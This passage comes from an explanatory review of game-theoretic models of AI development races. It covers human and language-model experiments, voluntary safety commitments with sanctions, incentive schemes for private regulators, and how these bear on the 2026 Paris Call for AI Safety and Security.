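They then looked for other patterns in the data, and the clearest was that participants tended to choose UNSAFE after their rival did. For a player who had just chosen SAFE and was in an average position, the odds of choosing UNSAFE were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen UNSAFE. This estimate fell to about 1.3 times, and narrowly missed statistical significance, in a model that let each pair have its own general tendency to choose UNSAFE.

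The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen SAFE, being one step further behind was associated with about a third higher odds of choosing UNSAFE. That result was barely significant, and not significant when the regression left out the player's first move. For players who had just chosen UNSAFE, the estimated association was negative. These analyses were exploratory, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading them as cause and effect.

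Still, the results don't fit well with the early finding that conditional strategies change nothing. Fernández Domingos and Han added a second conditional strategy, which starts UNSAFE and then copies the rival. When this strategy is included, always playing SAFE is never stable. Against an always-safe rival, one unsafe move wins the race by half a step, and in a nine-round race with a maximum setback risk of 90%, that move carries a risk of only 10%.

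At the 90% maximum, the only stable strategy is to start SAFE and then copy the rival. Against a reckless rival, a player using this strategy stays half a step behind and gives up the prize, but keeps its round earnings without risking a setback. This is worthwhile here because the prize averages only about 11 points per round, compared with 100 in Han's standard short race. The early finding therefore seems to hold only when the prize outweighs everything else and no player starts UNSAFE before switching to a conditional strategy.

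The expanded model also predicts human behaviour poorly unless it includes a lot of noise. With strong selection, it predicts UNSAFE rates of about 99%, 98% and 2% at the three risk levels. Fernández Domingos and Han fitted the data best with very weak selection and frequent random switching, which pull any prediction towards the middle. So the experiment supports the idea that people respond to their rivals, but gives little support to the sharp boundaries between zones. It also could not test the effect of harm to outsiders, because all the risk was private.

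### Language models in the same race

In August 2026 Han and another group of coauthors gave the game to seven language models (Pham, Dao-Sy et al., 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse*). Over the first five rounds, the models' share of UNSAFE choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 5 chose UNSAFE 33% of the time and humans 56%. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54%, but it played differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of play into eleven common patterns, and found all eleven among the humans but only a few in most of the models.

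The models also differed in what they responded to. Claude Opus 5 almost always played UNSAFE at the lowest risk and almost never at high risk, while people's choices changed much less with risk. Telling a model that its company's executive was highly risk-seeking instead of highly risk-averse raised its UNSAFE rate by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A developer's instructions to a model could therefore affect its choices more than the incentives in the game.

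Pham and colleagues warn that a model can produce plausible moves without following the game. When they tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, it recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time, but it updated the state of the race correctly in only 22.2% of cases and calculated expected payoffs correctly in 16.7%. Qwen was not one of the seven models in the comparison, and those seven may have tracked the race much better. But without the same test on each of them, their UNSAFE rates are not enough to tell whether they were weighing speed against risk or just responding to the wording of the prompt.

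## Voluntary safety commitments and the cost of enforcing them

Sanctions help in the dilemma zone but cause over-regulation in the innovation zone, and a regulator cannot tell early on which zone a technology is in.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes a scheme that works without this knowledge. Before the race, two developers can promise each other to play SAFE throughout. A developer who breaks this promise is sanctioned, but one who never made it is not, even if it plays UNSAFE.

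The agreement takes effect only if both sides accept it. This gives five strategies:

| Strategy | Commits? | With an agreement | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed safe team | yes | SAFE, never punishes | UNSAFE |
| Punisher | yes | SAFE, slows down a partner that cheats | UNSAFE |
| Cheat | yes | UNSAFE | UNSAFE |
| Open risk-taker | no | – | UNSAFE |
| Uncommitted safe team | no | – | SAFE |

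Committed safe teams and punishers both play UNSAFE against any team that refuses to commit, even a careful developer that just didn't want to sign.

### Why refusing brings no advantage

In the standard example from the last section, UNSAFE is 1.5 times as fast as SAFE. Two teams that keep an agreement earn about 51 each per round, before any cost of committing. If an open risk-taker meets a punisher, both play UNSAFE and earn about 77 × (1 − p) each per round, where p is the disaster risk. The open risk-taker therefore loses the advantage of racing against a cautious rival, which made recklessness so profitable before.

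In units of the prize per round, and ignoring everything else, punishers are risk-dominant against open risk-takers when

1/2 + (1 − p)s/2 > (1 − p)s/2 + (1 − p)s/2, or p > 1 − 1/s.

This is the lower boundary of the dilemma zone. At a disaster risk of 10%, two reckless teams earn 69 each, so open risk-taking spreads and nobody can sanction it. At 60%, they earn only 31 each, so commitment spreads. The regulator does not have to measure p or s for this to happen.

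The match is exact only if committing has no cost. Han and colleagues include a per-round cost for the options a team gives up by committing, but they do not state the value they used. If this cost applies only when an agreement forms, a value of 10 per round would raise the boundary from about 0.34 to 0.47, and reckless development would persist between those two values.

When p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 0.78 here, safe development spreads even without commitments. (The paper mixes up the zone numbers in a few places, but its inequalities are clear.) Han and colleagues report that uncommitted safe teams are the most common type at these risk levels and in the upper part of the dilemma zone. This is odd, because committed teams race recklessly against uncommitted ones and beat them to the prize. By the risk-dominance test, committed teams should do better unless the cost of committing is high,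 though development is safe whichever type prevails.

### Cheats and sanctions

Playing UNSAFE against teams that refuse to commit does not deter cheats, which commit and then break their word. A cheat facing a committed team that never punishes has the same advantage as a reckless team in the original race, so cheating spreads at any risk below 0.78. The scheme therefore also needs sanctions.

Han and colleagues ran the model with two kinds of punishment. In the efficient version, the punisher lowers its own speed by 0.3 to slow the cheat by 1. The punisher then moves at 0.7 and the cheat at 0.5, so the punisher wins the prize. In the inefficient version, the punisher lowers its own speed by 1 and stops completely, while the cheat still moves at 0.5 and eventually wins. In this version, punishers are risk-dominant against cheats only when the disaster risk is above 0.6.

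In both versions, open risk-takers prevailed at low risk, punishers in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and safe teams at higher risk. Some cheats could survive when punishment was inefficient. Cheats can also return after punishers have driven them out, because committed teams that never punish can replace punishers by chance, as in the race without commitments.

For comparison, Han and colleagues tested the same punishments without letting teams refuse to commit, as if every team had promised to be safe. Efficient punishment again led to over-regulation, and inefficient punishment left teams reckless in a large part of the dilemma zone. Voluntary commitment reduced both problems, and this held when selection was ten times weaker or stronger.

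An institution can replace the punishers and slow a cheat by a fixed amount whenever both teams have committed. In the standard example, a sanction of 1 cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, so any committed safe team beats it. But a fixed sanction matters less as the speed advantage grows. If UNSAFE is three times as fast as SAFE, the cheat still moves at 2 after the same sanction. Committed safe teams are then risk-dominant against cheats only above a risk of 0.83, although the dilemma zone starts at 0.67. Han and colleagues also got weaker results in the dilemma zone when they halved the sanction.

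This version assumes that the institution catches every cheat. Suppose instead that it catches each one with probability q and reduces that team's speed by 1 for the whole race. In the standard example, counting only the prize, q has to exceed about 24% at a disaster risk of 60% for committed safe teams to be risk-dominant, and about 46% at the lowest risk in the dilemma zone. An institution could therefore miss many breaches and still make cheating unprofitable, provided the sanction is heavy enough to make the cheat lose the race.

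Sanctions cost the institution nothing in this model. Han and colleagues leave to future work how to minimise the institution's costs while securing a desired level of safety, and they cite the earlier papers on cost-efficient incentives as a starting point. If the scheme worked, few developers would break their commitments, so the institution would probably spend most of its money checking those who had committed.

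### Risks that the scheme leaves alone

The scheme steers developers towards whatever benefits them most. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, a study of how to pay AI regulators, point out that voluntary agreements don't account for harm to anyone else. If a disaster does as much harm to outsiders as the prize is worth, the dilemma zone in the standard example starts at a risk of 0.17, as the last section showed, but commitment still spreads only above 0.33. Between those values, developers who openly take risks would prevail and escape sanction, even though society would be better off if they stopped taking those risks.

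A large speed advantage has a similar effect. If UNSAFE is four times as fast as SAFE, the boundary is 0.75, so commitment would not spread even at a 50% risk of disaster. Bova and colleagues use roughly these values to illustrate large language models, and they conclude that regulation would mostly be over-regulation in that case. That conclusion is hard to accept unless the developer bears nearly all of the loss. Bova and colleagues themselves say that harm to society is very plausible, and that over-regulation stops being an important concern once that harm is big enough.

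The commitment model also has only two developers. Han and colleagues expect broadly the same results with more developers, but leave agreements among larger groups to future work. An agreement that needs everyone's consent would be more fragile in a larger group, because a single refusal would release the others from their promises.

### Paying for participation and vigilance

Developers may need a reason to join an agreement as well as to keep it. According to Bova and colleagues, Han found in a 2022 model of conventional social dilemmas that incentives to join matter as much as incentives to comply. In the AI race, the threat that committed developers will respond recklessly already removes the advantage of refusing to join. A reward for joining would matter more if they were unwilling to carry out that threat.

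Ogbo, Song and Han (2025), in *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, model an institution that divides a fixed budget per head between getting firms to join an agreement and getting them to keep it. In their game, two firms each choose between a more and a less profitable technology, and do best if they choose different ones and share the gains. When the institution spent the whole budget on compliance, rewarding firms that kept the agreement always produced more coordination than punishing those that broke it. With a budget of 1 per head and a large difference in profit between the technologies, moving reward money from compliance to participation steadily reduced coordination, almost to zero. Paying firms to join can therefore reduce coordination if it leaves too little money to make them keep the agreement. Ogbo and colleagues look for the best use of a given budget,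 whereas a least-cost calculation would look for the smallest budget that achieves a desired result.

Enforcing commitments also requires someone to detect breaches. Bova and colleagues model a market in which AI companies must hire private regulators and the government pays those regulators an incentive. A high-quality regulator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a low-quality one never does but saves 1 in costs. Companies see which kind they face before choosing how to behave, and some are safe only when the regulator is high-quality.

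The government can pay a bounty for each unsafe company caught. Or it can pay every regulator and take the money back from those that miss an unsafe company, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive. With a payment of 1.2, regulators earn:

| Companies are | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
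| safe only if the regulator is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

The bounty fails because a good regulator deters the unsafe behaviour it is paid to catch. Regulators then stop investing, and companies become unsafe again. The vigilant incentive rewards good regulators for deterrence, but it can also fail if companies become safe whatever the regulator does. Low-quality regulators then earn more than good ones, and companies can become reckless again once those regulators have taken over.

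For the vigilant incentive to work against companies that adapt to their regulator, the payment per company must exceed

(extra cost of high quality) / (1 − d²),

where d is the probability that a low-quality regulator catches an unsafe company. With the numbers above, the minimum is 1. If low-quality regulators caught 30% of unsafe companies, it would be 1.10. Paying much more than the minimum reduced welfare in the model, because regulators then kept investing, and kept slowing companies down, where the risk was low.

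Bova and colleagues suggest that private regulators could also enforce voluntary safety agreements, since better detection would make the promises more credible. The combination seems natural because the commitment model assumes that violations are detected.

*Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings* (2022), by Theodor Cimpeanu, Han and coauthors, extends the model to uneven networks, where a few developers have many connections and most have few. The conflict between individual and collective interests was much weaker on these networks, and intervening with a minority of developers could influence the whole population.

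*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) added users who can pay to check whether a developer's system is safe. Suppose a developer earns 4 per round from a user, safety costs 1, the penalty for unsafe development is 0.5, and they interact for ten rounds. If the user never checks, the developer earns 3 per round by being safe and 3.5 by being unsafe. If the user checks and leaves after one bad round, being unsafe earns an average of 0.35 per round over the ten rounds. But because checking is costly, users are tempted to stop once most developers are safe. Bashir and colleagues found that safe and widely used AI needs a penalty larger than the cost of safety, and checks cheap enough for users to make at least occasionally. The penalty in their model is fixed, and imposing it costs a regulator nothing.

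None of these models computes the smallest budget that would secure a chosen level of AI safety. Bova and colleagues' minimum payment comes closest, but it is the cost of making one regulator diligent, not the total cost of making a given share of development safe. It also excludes the cost of the government's own monitoring, which the scheme needs to detect what regulators have missed. Bova and colleagues leave a fuller assessment of costs and benefits to future work.

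### The Paris Call

Governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Prime Minister of Canada's earlier *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies and describes the declaration as still open to new endorsements. Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

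Han's scheme works only if others can observe breaches. The Paris Call's commitments help with this: developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks and to having ways of shutting models down, and governments commit to offering whistleblowers secure channels. However, developers need only support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and Stanciuc notes that there are no shared risk limits. It would be easy to tell that a company had no shutdown mechanism, but much harder to show that it had evaluated a model too little.

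The scheme also needs a credible sanction, and the declaration names no penalty for breaking a promise. The French safety group CeSIA said that it lacks enforcement power. The signatories do commit to following safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight, so a government could add penalties through its own law. Until one does, a company that signs and then cuts corners is like an unpunished cheat in the model, where such cheats spread throughout the dilemma zone.

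The biggest difference is that in the model, a promise binds a developer only if its rival makes the same promise. The Paris Call has no such condition, so a signatory that keeps its promise stays cautious even against a reckless rival that never signed. In the model's dilemma zone, that signatory loses the race and other developers copy the rival.

The Paris Call should not necessarily release its signatories from their promises whenever a rival stays out. Google and Meta may develop AI carefully without having signed, but the punishers in Han's model would still race recklessly against them. If that led to a disaster, much of the harm could fall on people outside the race. Governments could penalize refusal to sign in safer ways, for example by buying AI only from companies that have signed, but Han and colleagues did not model such measures.
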